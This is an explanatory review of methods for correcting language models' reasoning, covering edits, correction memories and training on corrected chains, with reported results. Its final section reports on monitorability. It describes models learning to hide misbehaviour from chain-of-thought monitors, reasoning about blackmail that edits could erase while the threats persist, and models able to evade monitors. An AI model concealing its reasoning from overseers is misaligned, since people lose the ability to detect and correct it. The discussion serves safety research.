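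Trying both methods on the same questions is usually more efficient. For example, if we restart each of 200 wrong answers twice, once with the edit and once without, both restarts might succeed on 50 questions, only the edited one on 70, and only the unedited one on 10. The totals are again 120 and 60, but the margin of error shrinks to about 8 points with half as many questions. Running each restart several times would reduce the noise further, although eight continuations of one question don't count as eight separate questions.

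Plain resampling doesn't rule out the possibility that any interruption might have helped. Von Recum and colleagues tried adding the word "Wait" after their changes to the logic problems. When the change was the opening of an unrelated reasoning chain, placed near the start, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems passed by about 20 points. After a planted wrong step, it raised the share by less than one point. A third group, in which the editor inserts only "Wait" at the error, would show whether the content of the correction mattered or the model only needed a prompt to recheck its reasoning.

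The test should also mix in answers that were already right, without telling the editor which ones they are. Suppose the editor reviews 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and editing fixes 9 more of those than resampling would have. If the editor also "corrects" a sound step in 10 of the 70 right answers, and the model follows 6 of those corrections to a wrong answer, the net gain is 3. A test with only wrong answers would have shown a gain of 9. Any net gain applies only to the answers under review, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the correction helps on new tasks.

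## Carrying a correction into later answers without retraining

A correction can affect later answers without changing the model's weights if it stays in the conversation, or if software stores it and inserts it into later prompts.

### The rest of the conversation

The most detailed measurement comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system with no human editors. Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote long factual answers to 999 questions on biography, medicine, law and academic citations. A small detector used the model's internal activity to flag claims that looked false. The software then prompted the model, in a separate session, to keep, correct or withdraw each flagged claim.

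In one condition, the software inserted each correction right after the wrong claim, and the model continued the answer from there. In the other, the software recorded the corrections but kept them out of the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, then counted the false claims. The table gives averages over three runs for the original model and a version trained to make better corrections.

| Model | False claims per answer, corrections kept out | False claims per answer, corrections left in | Detected errors properly corrected or withdrawn (corrections left in) |
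|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 | 13.0 | 21% |
| Trained | 15.8 | 9.6 | 58% |

Leaving the corrections in the text reduced false claims by 26% in the original model and 39% in the trained one. The claims being corrected stayed in the answer and should have counted as errors, so the reduction should come from what the model wrote afterwards. If the grader didn't count some claims because the next sentence withdrew them, the true effect is smaller.

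The original model's corrections were mostly bad, yet its later errors still fell by about a quarter, so the content of the corrections may matter less than their presence. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the corrections make the model more cautious. The trained model made slightly fewer checkable claims when corrections were in the text (59 per answer, down from 63), but that difference is too small to explain the whole reduction in errors. Inserting a neutral phrase such as "let me check that" at the same points would help show how much the content contributes.

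If caution explains the benefit, editing the chain may not have the same effect, because the edit removes the mistake. Prasad and colleagues left both the mistake and its correction in view.

Bad corrections carry over too. In one answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, an inserted correction wrongly stated that the model knew of no such case. The model then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way. The detector also mistakenly flagged about one true claim per answer, and the trained model corrected or withdrew almost all of these claims.

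Early in the project, the researchers wrote some corrections by hand. The model sometimes recognised that it hadn't written the text and mentioned a "you" who had stepped in. This happened less often with corrections the model wrote, which fits the earlier distinction between on-policy and off-policy text.

These corrections only had to last for the rest of one answer. *SafeWork-R1* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), a report on a reasoning model of the same name, describes a test in which corrected questions were asked again. The model answered over 90% of them correctly when its input contained the final corrected reasoning chain, and about 60% when it contained the full correction dialogue. So having the correction in the conversation did not reliably prevent a wrong answer, even to the same question. The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the model could copy the worked solution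 in the corrected chain.

The report's success rates for four rounds of correction by dialogue are identical to those that Zhou and colleagues reported for Qwen-VL-Max on STEM20K. But the report attributes them to SafeWork-R1, on 10,830 questions that the model had first answered wrongly. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 10,830 is the number of questions that Qwen-VL-Max first answered correctly, so the two descriptions probably can't both be right. The 90% and 60% come from a separate experiment, which the report describes in one sentence without a sample size.

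### How a correction memory works

A simple correction memory brings a correction into a new conversation in three steps:

1. *Store.* After a correction, the software saves the question $q_i$, the faulty step $s_i$ and the corrected step $\tilde{s}_i$.
2. *Retrieve.* When a new question $q$ arrives, the software compares it with the stored questions and picks the most similar one, or the most similar few.
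3. *Insert.* It adds the retrieved entry to the prompt, and the model answers.

With a single retrieved entry, this is

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ \mathrm{sim}(q, q_i), \qquad \text{answer} \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q_{i^*}, s_{i^*}, \tilde{s}_{i^*}, q).$$

The similarity score can be based on shared words, with rare words counting for more. Alternatively, a second model can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software can compare the lists. Embeddings can match "box" with "carton", which a word search would miss.

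*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) gives an example of how stored corrections can help with later questions. A user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, and the system answers yes. The user tells it that a penny is made of copper. The system's second attempt includes the statement that magnets attract copper, which the user marks as false. The memory now contains "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper". When the user asks about a copper pan, the software retrieves the second sentence and the system answers correctly.

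Suppose someone asks whether a magnet can attract a British penny from 2005. The wording is almost the same as in the original question, so the software would retrieve both sentences, and the model would probably answer no. But British pennies made since 1992 are copper-plated steel, which a magnet attracts. A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the match is very close. The stored fact would have to specify which pennies it applies to.

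### Teaching by a program and by people

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built TeachMe around an 11-billion-parameter language model whose weights stayed fixed during teaching. For each possible answer, the model writes a short argument from a few premises, then checks whether it rates each premise as true. TeachMe chooses the answer with the best-scoring argument. A user who disagrees can reject a premise or supply a missing fact, and TeachMe stores the correction as a sentence.

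For a new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five stored sentences by word overlap. It shows them to the model and also makes the model try an argument that starts from each one, so the model at least considers every retrieved correction.

Most of the evidence comes from a simulated user. This program went through 4,957 training questions from OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Whenever TeachMe was wrong, the program stored the key fact that the dataset gives for that question. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, it rose from 73.6% to 75.9%.

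These gains partly recover accuracy the model lost by arguing from premises. With no written argument or memory, the same model scored 75.2% and 74.1%, only 1.8 points below the taught system on each dataset. The test questions also often relied on facts that had come up in training. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had to divide QuaRTz differently to create that overlap.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation then taught TeachMe. Each corrected its answers to five OBQA questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and TeachMe answered 26 new questions that depended on the same five facts. The next table compares this test with the simulated one on OBQA. The number of right answers that became wrong after the program's teaching isn't published, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

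| | Program as teacher | Eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers | 500 | 208 |
| Right before teaching | 363 (72.6%) | about 79 (38%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 74 of 137 (54%) | 41 of about 129 (32%) |
| Right answers broken | 52 of 363 (14%) | 7 of about 79 (9%) |
| Accuracy after teaching | 77.0% | 55% |

The people fixed a smaller share of the wrong answers than the program did, so their 17-point gain doesn't mean they taught better. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that were hard for TeachMe, which left many more errors to fix and fewer right answers to lose. In the simulated test, the memory made about seven right answers wrong for every ten wrong answers it fixed.

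A single stored fact could help with one question and hurt with another. One user taught TeachMe that "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate." This helped it answer that some birds find locations by magnetic patterns, when it had previously chosen eggs. But TeachMe also retrieved the fact for a question about which creature breathes water through gills. Though irrelevant, the fact changed the scores slightly, and TeachMe switched its answer from salmon to penguins.

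Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 cases in the simulated test where the memory hadn't helped. In 27, the right fact was in the memory but the search missed it, and in another 12 the memory didn't contain it. The model argued badly in six cases and scored a wrong answer too highly in five, so searching was a bigger problem than reasoning. Even among 50 fixed answers, there were 12 where the system had retrieved an irrelevant fact and reached the right answer through an incoherent argument.

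Adding corrections didn't always help. Accuracy dipped when the program moved from 20% to 30% of the training questions, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues explain that a larger memory can produce more distracting matches. They tested only up to about 2,000 facts from a single teacher. If many users shared a memory, their corrections could contradict each other, or one person's mistake could affect everyone else's answers.

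### Storing advice instead of facts

Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, asked people for general lessons instead of corrections to single cases. Crowdworkers read a model's plans for everyday goals, such as seeing an alligator at the zoo. One plan allowed driving to the zoo before getting into the car. The feedback was "Get in a car before driving", which could apply to any plan that involves driving. To get advice this general, the researchers asked the crowdworkers how they would explain the error to a five-year-old.

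General advice has to be turned into a specific edit each time it is used. Tandon and colleagues trained a second model to do this, using 843 examples of faulty plans, feedback and corrections. The original model stayed unchanged, and new feedback went into the memory without further training.

To test the memory, the researchers took 72 plans and made a similar version of each. About a fifth of the changes only reworded the plan, and the rest replaced a detail with something analogous, such as a bus with a train. The system then had to correct a plan using feedback stored for its counterpart. Its edit exactly matched the reference edit for 12 of the 72 plans, compared with five for a model that received no feedback. With the correct feedback supplied directly, it matched 16. Many of the edits that didn't match were correct but worded differently.

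This setup guaranteed that relevant feedback existed and that the same correction would work on both plans. People wrote the feedback, but nobody used the system live. The system's benefit depended almost entirely on finding the right feedback. In a separate test with feedback meant for other plans, the share of exact matches fell from 38% to 3%, about the same as with no feedback (3.5%).

Much the same team built a memory for GPT-3 in *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022). The model generates an interpretation of a question, and the user corrects it. In one example, the model interprets "John has started using again after his mother passed" as a question about spending money. The software stores the user's feedback with the question and adds it to the prompt when a similar question arrives. The prompt also includes examples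 of how to respond to feedback, so GPT-3 needs no training. This design addresses misread questions, which Cai and colleagues' editors often couldn't fix by changing a single step.

These systems also differ in what they search. Madaan's and Tandon's systems compare the new question or plan with earlier ones. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also tried searching earlier questions, but searching the stored facts worked better. The best choice may depend on what the memory contains. A fact about copper shares words with new questions about copper, while advice such as "good plans shouldn't include redundant steps" shares few words with the plans it applies to.

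### Checking a stored fact against each step

EditCoT, from Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, uses stored facts to edit the model's reasoning directly. No person corrects anything. The system works as follows:

1. The original model answers the question and writes a chain of thought to support its answer.
2. The software uses each step of the chain to search a memory of new facts.
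3. The model judges whether a retrieved fact contradicts the chain, supports it or is irrelevant.
4. If there is a contradiction, a second model, trained for this task, rewrites the chain to include the new fact. The software then searches again with the revised chain.
5. Once no contradictions remain, or the system reaches a set limit, the original model answers from the edited chain.

In one example, the question is which continent the type of music played by Sérgio Mendes came from. The original chain goes from bossa nova to Brazil to South America. The memory contains the deliberately false fact that bossa nova came from the German Empire, so the edited chain ends in Europe. Tests of this kind often use false facts because the model can't already know them.

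Searching with each step may avoid some of the missed matches in TeachMe. The question about Mendes's music doesn't mention Brazil and may not mention bossa nova, so a search based only on the question could easily miss the relevant fact, whereas the model's chain includes both terms.

The check for contradictions also helps. On 300 questions that each required several facts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.3% with the full system and 32.3% without the check. On the larger set of 3,000 questions, EditCoT scored 35.4%, compared with 9.7% for retrieving facts and adding them to the prompt. Another method, which builds a network of linked facts, reached 54.1% with the same model but didn't suit the other datasets in the study. The scoring is lenient for all these results, because the benchmark words each question in three ways and counts it as correct if the model answers any version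 correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested questions that the stored facts shouldn't have affected. The unedited model answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 59.7% with EditCoT and 34.3% with plain retrieval. Irrelevant facts can greatly reduce accuracy when nothing checks them first, and even with EditCoT's check, accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

EditCoT's accuracy also fell by about 20% when its memory held the facts for 300 questions at once instead of one, while the accuracy of two competing methods fell by more than 30%. A memory of that size is still small for a product with many users.

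A memory like this could store human corrections, but these tests don't show how well that would work. The facts in them are short and clearly worded, and the benchmarks treat them as true, while a person's correction may be vague or apply only to the case being corrected. Memento-Skills can fix a bad entry because it revises its store, but TeachMe could only add to its memory.

### Proposals for reusing edits

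The *SafeWork-R1* report proposes, as future work, a database of past errors stored as embeddings, so that a correction can help with similar questions. It also claims that its editing method generalises well to questions with changed numbers, formats or images, but gives no figures for this in the text. The only figures for reuse are the 90% and 60% for repeated questions.

The Shanghai team built a way to shorten a corrected chain, which could help decide what to store. A small model repeatedly simplifies the edited chain, and the software keeps each shorter version only if SafeWork-R1 still gives the right answer from it. The process stops after four failures in a row. However, this finds the shortest hint that works for the original question, which for the egg sum might be just "the answer is 26". That hint wouldn't help with any other question. Also testing each version on a few related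 questions would favour hints with a more general lesson.

Yoo proposes a different kind of reuse for Co-CoT. The system would save each original step together with the user's revision. It could then use these pairs to choose, from several generated answers, the one most like the user's earlier revisions. It could also use them to add a note to the prompt, such as "User prefers counterexamples over assumptions". Yoo did not test either method.

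Both methods would learn the user's preferences rather than which steps were wrong. That may suit questions where reasonable people want different things from the reasoning, such as how to treat minority dialects fairly, the subject of Yoo's example. It is riskier for factual questions, because if a user has repeatedly changed correct steps to wrong ones, the system would favour answers with the same mistakes.

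## Training the model on corrections

Training changes the model's weights, so a correction can affect every later conversation without the model having to search for a stored memory. Training can also cause side effects. Both outcomes depend partly on which words of the edited reasoning the developer trains on.

### What the model can learn from an edited chain

In the egg example, the editor changes 2 × (16 − 3) = 25 to 26, and the model then calculates a week's takings as 7 × 26 = \$182. A developer could train the model to imitate the whole corrected chain, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This raises the probability of every token in the chain. If the chain has 50 tokens and each counts equally, the 26 supplies a fiftieth of the training signal. Training on the other 49 mostly teaches the model to repeat phrasing it happened to use.

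Reinforcement learning doesn't need the edit at all. The model answers the question $n$ times, a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and every token in answer $i$ becomes more or less likely according to

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j.$$

Suppose nine of ten attempts give the right answer, 26, and one gives 25. Each right answer gets 0.1 and the wrong one gets −0.9. In the wrong chain, the correct subtraction 16 − 3 gets the same −0.9 as the 25. This cancels out over the whole group, because the subtraction also appears in the nine right chains, where it gets a total of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. But long chains differ from each other in hundreds of places, so it takes many samples to isolate the step that mattered. If all ten attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing.

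Training only on the corrected words avoids both problems. Let $s$ be all the text before the error and $\tilde{y}$ the correction. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$\ell = -\log P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid s).$$

Here $s$ ends with "2 × (16 − 3) =" and $\tilde{y}$ is 26. In the invented example from earlier, the model already gives 26 a probability of 0.9, so the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If a model gave 26 a probability of 0.1, the loss would be $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. Training raises the model's internal score for the correct token in proportion to $1 - P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid s)$, so the increase is nine times larger for the second model, and correcting a habitual error therefore changes a model much more than correcting an occasional slip.

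Training on a correction such as "2 × 13 = 26" makes that text more likely, but the loss doesn't determine what else changes. The model could become better at doubling numbers, or it could just become more likely to write 26 after an equals sign. One example fits both outcomes, so training needs many corrections that share the intended lesson and differ in most other ways.

### Edit-based training

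Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, used this loss to train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as writing it in capital letters or without commas. The instructions came from *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark on which open reasoning models followed the instructions in fewer than a quarter of their reasoning chains. The experiment therefore concerned instruction-following rather than the correction of faulty logic. The edits were all automated. Scripts handled capitals, commas and most word limits, and OpenAI's GPT-5 handled edits that needed some understanding of the text.

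The procedure resembles the repeated editing and restarting described earlier:

1. Qwen3-32B answers a question that comes with an instruction about the reasoning.
2. The editor finds the earliest point where the chain breaks the instruction and changes as little as possible.
3. The model continues from the edited prefix, and the editor checks the new text. After ten rounds, the software discards any chain that still breaks the instruction.
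4. Training raises the probability of the corrected tokens, each at the point where the model went wrong.

The corrections averaged fewer than two tokens. In one example, the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English. The model starts in English, and the editor swaps in a little Chinese until the model continues in Chinese. The model then gives its final answer in Chinese too, so the last edit switches the answer to English.

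To limit side effects, a second term in the loss penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities on the text it wrote after each edit.

Yakovleva and colleagues tried two versions. With fixed edits, the editor corrected a set of chains once, before training. With renewed edits, the model kept writing new chains as it trained, and the editor corrected its current mistakes. The table compares both with other kinds of training. All figures are percentages, and those for trained models are averages over three runs.

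| Test | Before training | Imitating the whole edited chain | Imitating GPT-5's chains | Rewarding compliance | Fixed edits | Renewed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions used in training | 13 | 40.3 | 92 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
| Same instructions, different source of questions | 21 | 57.1 | 96.8 | 80 | 96.6 | 95 |
| New kinds of instruction | 2 | 5 | 63 | 30 | 68.4 | 34 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad maths, no instruction) | 61 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

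The cleanest comparison is between imitating the whole edited chain and training on fixed edits, because both used the same chains. Training on only the corrected words instead of the whole chain raised compliance from 40.3% to 87%. The two methods also differed in regularisation, but fixed edits still produced higher compliance when the researchers removed the second term.

Rewarding compliance worked unevenly. Before training, the model never reasoned in JSON, a structured data format. Reward training left compliance at 0% in all three runs, as expected if there were no successes to reward. Training on fixed edits raised it to 75%, and training on renewed edits raised it to 95%. On a second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron, overall compliance started at 8% and rose to 13% with rewards, 79% with fixed edits and 96% with renewed edits.

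Imitating GPT-5 produced good compliance, but maths accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and Qwen's own. Accuracy fell much less in the edit-based versions. Of the 400 problems in IMO-AnswerBench, the version trained on fixed edits got about 16 fewer right, and the version trained on renewed edits about 8 fewer. The smaller loss is within the variation between training runs.

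### Why renewed edits transferred less

Renewed edits did best on the trained instructions but only half as well as fixed edits on new ones. The new instructions asked for a draft answer between tags, four labelled sections in a set order, or a comparison of two approaches. Fixed edits did better on all three, especially the comparison (89% against 38%).

Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the cause is the range of mistakes the corrections cover. Once renewed training has repaired the common violations, the editor's new corrections mostly cover the rare ones that remain, all within the six trained categories, while fixed edits continue to cover the full range of the original model's failures. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

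Another possibility is that renewed training moved the model further from where it started. Without the penalty for drifting, fixed edits scored 30% on new instructions instead of 68.4%, and results varied widely between runs. The renewed version scored a similar 34%, also with wide variation. It did have the penalty, but its learning rate (the size of each weight change) stayed constant, while the fixed version's shrank during training. The maths scores suggest otherwise, since renewed edits preserved slightly more of the model's original ability. Comparing the two versions at equal compliance, with the same learning rate, would help to separate these explanations.

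Renewed edits would be hard to get from human editors, who would have to keep correcting new reasoning chains throughout a training run. A representative run took about ten hours. People could realistically supply fixed edits, which also transferred better.

### Intervention training

The method in *InT* is meant to correct wrong reasoning. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, edits its own work using a reference solution that it doesn't have when solving the problem. It compares its failed attempt with the reference, identifies the first wrong step, and writes a single replacement. The researchers threw out replacements that contained the final answer.

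Before any training, they tested the corrections on 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They restarted it from different points and counted successes:

| What the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.098 |
| The sound steps before the error | 31 | 0.073 |
| The same steps, with the error left in | 29 | 0.071 |
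| The same steps plus a correction written without the reference | 47 | 0.171 |
| The same steps plus a correction written with the reference | 80 | 1.56 |
| The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model as editor | 101 | 2.87 |

The rise from 0.07% to 1.56% is about twentyfold, but the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 32 attempts per problem, or 10,688 in all. Solving 31 problems takes at least 31 successes, which would be at least 0.29% of those attempts, not 0.073%. The first four rows all have this discrepancy. The figures would be consistent with 128 attempts per problem, and the gain would still be about twentyfold. With 32 attempts, it would be less than sixfold. Either way, the corrections more than doubled the number of problems solved, and the comparison includes plain resampling, which many tests of editing leave out.

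The model's corrections helped little without the reference solution, so these results are better evidence about an editor who knows the answer than about one who has to work out what went wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its corrections. They compared four choices of training text, using 235 problems:

| Text used for training | Problems solved | Attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
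| Steps before the error and the correction, if at least one continuation succeeded | 202 | 7.71 |
| The same, including corrections that never led to success | 196 | 5.06 |
| The correction without the earlier steps | 162 | 2.87 |
| The earlier steps, the correction and everything after it | 111 | 2.31 |

Like edit-based training, intervention training did much worse when the model also imitated the text after the correction. The researchers think this narrows the range of continuations the model will later explore. The two methods differ in how they treat the text before the error. *InT* reports that including it was important, because a model that starts a problem differently will make different mistakes, and the correction will no longer apply. Yakovleva and colleagues left that text out of their main loss and still got good results, perhaps because an instruction such as "use capitals"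 applies however the model reasons, whereas a corrected step in a proof is useful only after the steps that lead to it.

Fine-tuning prepared the model for reinforcement learning, and the next table gives scores after both stages. Scores on the first two tests are for single attempts. On the other two, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The averages cover these four tests and leave out the training problems, which the paper includes in its own average.

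| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Whole solutions rewritten by the model, then RL | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| Corrections, then RL | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

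The paper's headline result is a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench. About 12 of those points came from reinforcement learning alone, and the corrections added two. Across the four tests, the corrections added about three points to the seven from reinforcement learning. The scores have no error bars. This version of IMO-AnswerBench has only 40 hand-picked problems, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the edit-based experiment. Other problems from the same benchmark were in the training pool.

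Training the model to imitate complete reference solutions, some of them written by people, made it worse. This fits the distinction between on-policy and off-policy text, since the original model assigned the lowest probability to the reference solutions and the highest to the corrected chains. The corrected chains were so probable because the corrections typically took up fewer than 200 tokens in answers of nearly 7,000. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found something similar when language models edited human-written solutions to add reasoning habits. Training on the edited solutions helped slightly, just enough to match an ordinary model that doesn't reason at length.

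These results favour editing as a way to use people's knowledge in training. Unlike writing a whole solution, writing one step leaves most of the chain in the model's own words. But in both training methods, every correction came from a program or a model rather than a person.

### Training on corrections by people

Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), a team from Amazon and two universities, collected corrections from people for *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*. Ten annotators spent close to a month on about 2,200 short explanations (the paper's counts for its two datasets add up to 2,361). The questions came from StrategyQA and from Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.

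Each annotator saw the question and the model's explanation, split into steps. They first broke the question into simpler ones, a task the researchers added because it improved the rest of the annotators' work. They then edited the explanation in a text box prefilled with the model's version, chose the type of error, and described it. In one case, the model had answered that the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* was still alive. One step correctly named Robin Williams, and the annotator changed the next to say that he died in 2014. The most common error was missing facts, which occurred in about half of the explanations.

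The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on this material and tested it on about 200 new questions from each dataset:

| Method | StrategyQA (%) | Sports Understanding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training, four examples in the prompt | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| Training to write the corrected explanation and to identify errors | 60.8 | 74.7 |
| The same, with a vote that gives less weight to answers the model thinks are wrong | 57.9 | 68.2 |
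| Training to revise an existing answer | 55.5 | 75.8 |

The best method gained about 16 points on sports questions and a negligible amount on StrategyQA. A likely reason is that sports questions repeat the same two steps, finding the athlete's sport and checking whether the action belongs to it. In two of the paper's three examples, the untrained model correctly identified an ice hockey player and an ice hockey action, then labeled the sentence implausible. A few hundred corrections can fix a fault like that. StrategyQA questions have less in common, so learning a fact needed for one, such as when Robin Williams died, doesn't help with the next.

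Leaving out the error types or descriptions did little harm and sometimes helped, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the corrected explanations. But Joshi and colleagues trained on each whole corrected explanation, without marking the words that people had changed. They also didn't compare the edited explanations with correct ones written from scratch, so the gain on sports questions shows that the training material was useful but not that editing was the best way to produce it. The mistakes came from two models older than Llama 2, so many corrections may have addressed errors that Llama 2 wouldn't have made.

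Training also changed how the model judged its own explanations. On StrategyQA, the share of faulty explanations it recognised rose from 9.7% to 100%, but the share of sound ones it recognised fell from 92.0% to 29.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 21.8% to 89.5%, though calling every explanation faulty would have scored 85.7%. The model had mostly learned to call explanations faulty, as might be expected from the annotators' data, in which over four fifths of the StrategyQA explanations contained an error.

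It is hard to find published results on training with long reasoning chains that newer models wrote and people edited. The annotation procedure in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, where people add hints until a chain is acceptable, could supply suitable chains. A direct test would train one copy of a model on people's edits and another on automated edits of the same errors.

### Whether a trained chain still shows the reasoning

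Critics of training on chains of thought worry that a model can learn to write better-looking reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites evidence from the company's own researchers that models penalised directly for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. For that reason, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its two gpt-oss models.

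OpenAI has also explained why a chain of thought tends to be informative when it isn't penalised. If nothing written in the chain lowers the reward, training doesn't push the model to leave out thoughts that help it reach a good answer. If the text is penalised, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping either the plan or the sentence that mentions it. When the plan still earns reward, dropping only the sentence earns more than dropping the plan.

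Correcting 25 to 26, by contrast, improves both the text and the behaviour if the model uses that line, because the new number changes the answer. If the model gets its answer some other way, training on the edit changes only the written reasoning. This is most likely to happen if an editor deletes every line about blackmail from the email assistant's reasoning, particularly if threats still achieve the assistant's goal.

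Edit-based training produced a mild example of the problem. In a further experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft a response, review it against the user's requirements, and revise it if the review found a violation. GPT-5.4, as the editor, corrected mistaken reviews and added missing ones. The trained model followed the procedure in 92% of responses. It satisfied 96% of single requirements of the kinds used in training, up from 85%, and 91% of other kinds, compared with 93% before. But it caught and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement. Most of the faulty drafts were followed by a review that missed the fault, so a reader who saw that the model had reviewed its draft would have had too much confidence in the response.

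Researchers also disagree about whether obedient reasoning is desirable. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives results from March 2026 for 13 models told, for example, to reason in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI considers this reassuring, because a model that can't control its chain probably can't disguise it from a monitor (a person or program that reads chains for signs of misbehaviour). Edit-based training raises almost the same ability from 13% to 97%. Yakovleva and colleagues accept that someone could use their method to suppress reasoning that matters for safety, but argue that others could inspect the instruction and the edits.

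The March range is already out of date. The trade publication Forkast puts this measure at 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from its chains. OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors when instructed to, but still describes informative chains as a core goal. These reports don't show that training on chains caused the decrease. Forkast describes an architectural change that makes Astra's reasoning less legible, which would be a separate problem.

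OpenAI's stated policy is not to apply direct optimisation pressure to the chains of thought of its frontier models. Edit-based training applies such pressure, so a company with this policy would have to make an exception for it. Companies have also applied such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for exposing chains of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had affected two earlier models.

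OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training samples. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect was unlikely to be substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern was a rare effect that general tests would miss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one chain of thought in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those chains, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall score for informativeness stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

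According to the same review, accidental grading may not be the largest influence. OpenAI is known to fine-tune some models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on uninformative chains of thought. Rewarding good final answers can also change how a model reasons. A reader commented under the review that fine-tuning on chains might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the chains came from a well-behaved model. The same concern applies to chains that people have tidied up.

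Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reply that the right kind of training can make chains more informative. Their objective increases the mutual information between the chain $C$ and the output $Y$,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H$ is entropy, so it measures how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. They tested it on three models whose chains other training had made less informative, and recovered most or all of the loss. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models with undamaged chains. The objective alone wouldn't guarantee an honest chain, because "so the answer is (B)" predicts the output perfectly without revealing that a professor's hint was the reason. The improvement in predicting unsafe behaviour is therefore better evidence than a higher value of $I(C;Y)$.

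A developer could add such a stage after training on corrections, but neither the edit-based nor the intervention experiments measured whether chains became less informative. Researchers could measure this by running OpenAI's released datasets and code on a model before and after the corrections. It would also help to repeat the earlier number test. If changing 26 to 27 in the egg chain altered the answer before training but not after, the model has learned to write the line without using it.

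## Testing how far a correction reaches

Whether a correction goes into a memory or into the model's weights, someone has to check which later answers it has changed. A good way to do this is to ask the corrected question first, then questions that are less and less like it.

Suppose a small model keeps making the same mistake with discounts. When asked for the original price of a coat that costs \$80 after 20% off, it adds 20% of \$80 and writes 80 × 1.20 = 96. But the discount was 20% of the original price, which means \$80 is 80% of that price, so an editor corrects the line to 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100.

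### Five distances from the corrected case

| Test | Example | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question in a new conversation | The coat again | The correction outlasted the conversation | The model may be repeating "\$100" |
| Paraphrase | A shop cuts a coat's price by a fifth, to \$80. What was it before? | The effect doesn't depend on exact wording | The model may still be repeating "\$100" |
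| New question, same kind of error | A lamp costs \$45 after 10% off (answer: \$50) | The model can use the method with new numbers | The method may work only for shop prices |
| Different subject | A town's population fell 25% to 600 (answer: 800) | The method isn't limited to shopping | The model may use it where it doesn't apply |
| Tasks that should stay the same | An \$80 coat goes up by 20% (answer: \$96); the capital of Peru | These tasks suffered no side effect | Other tasks may have |

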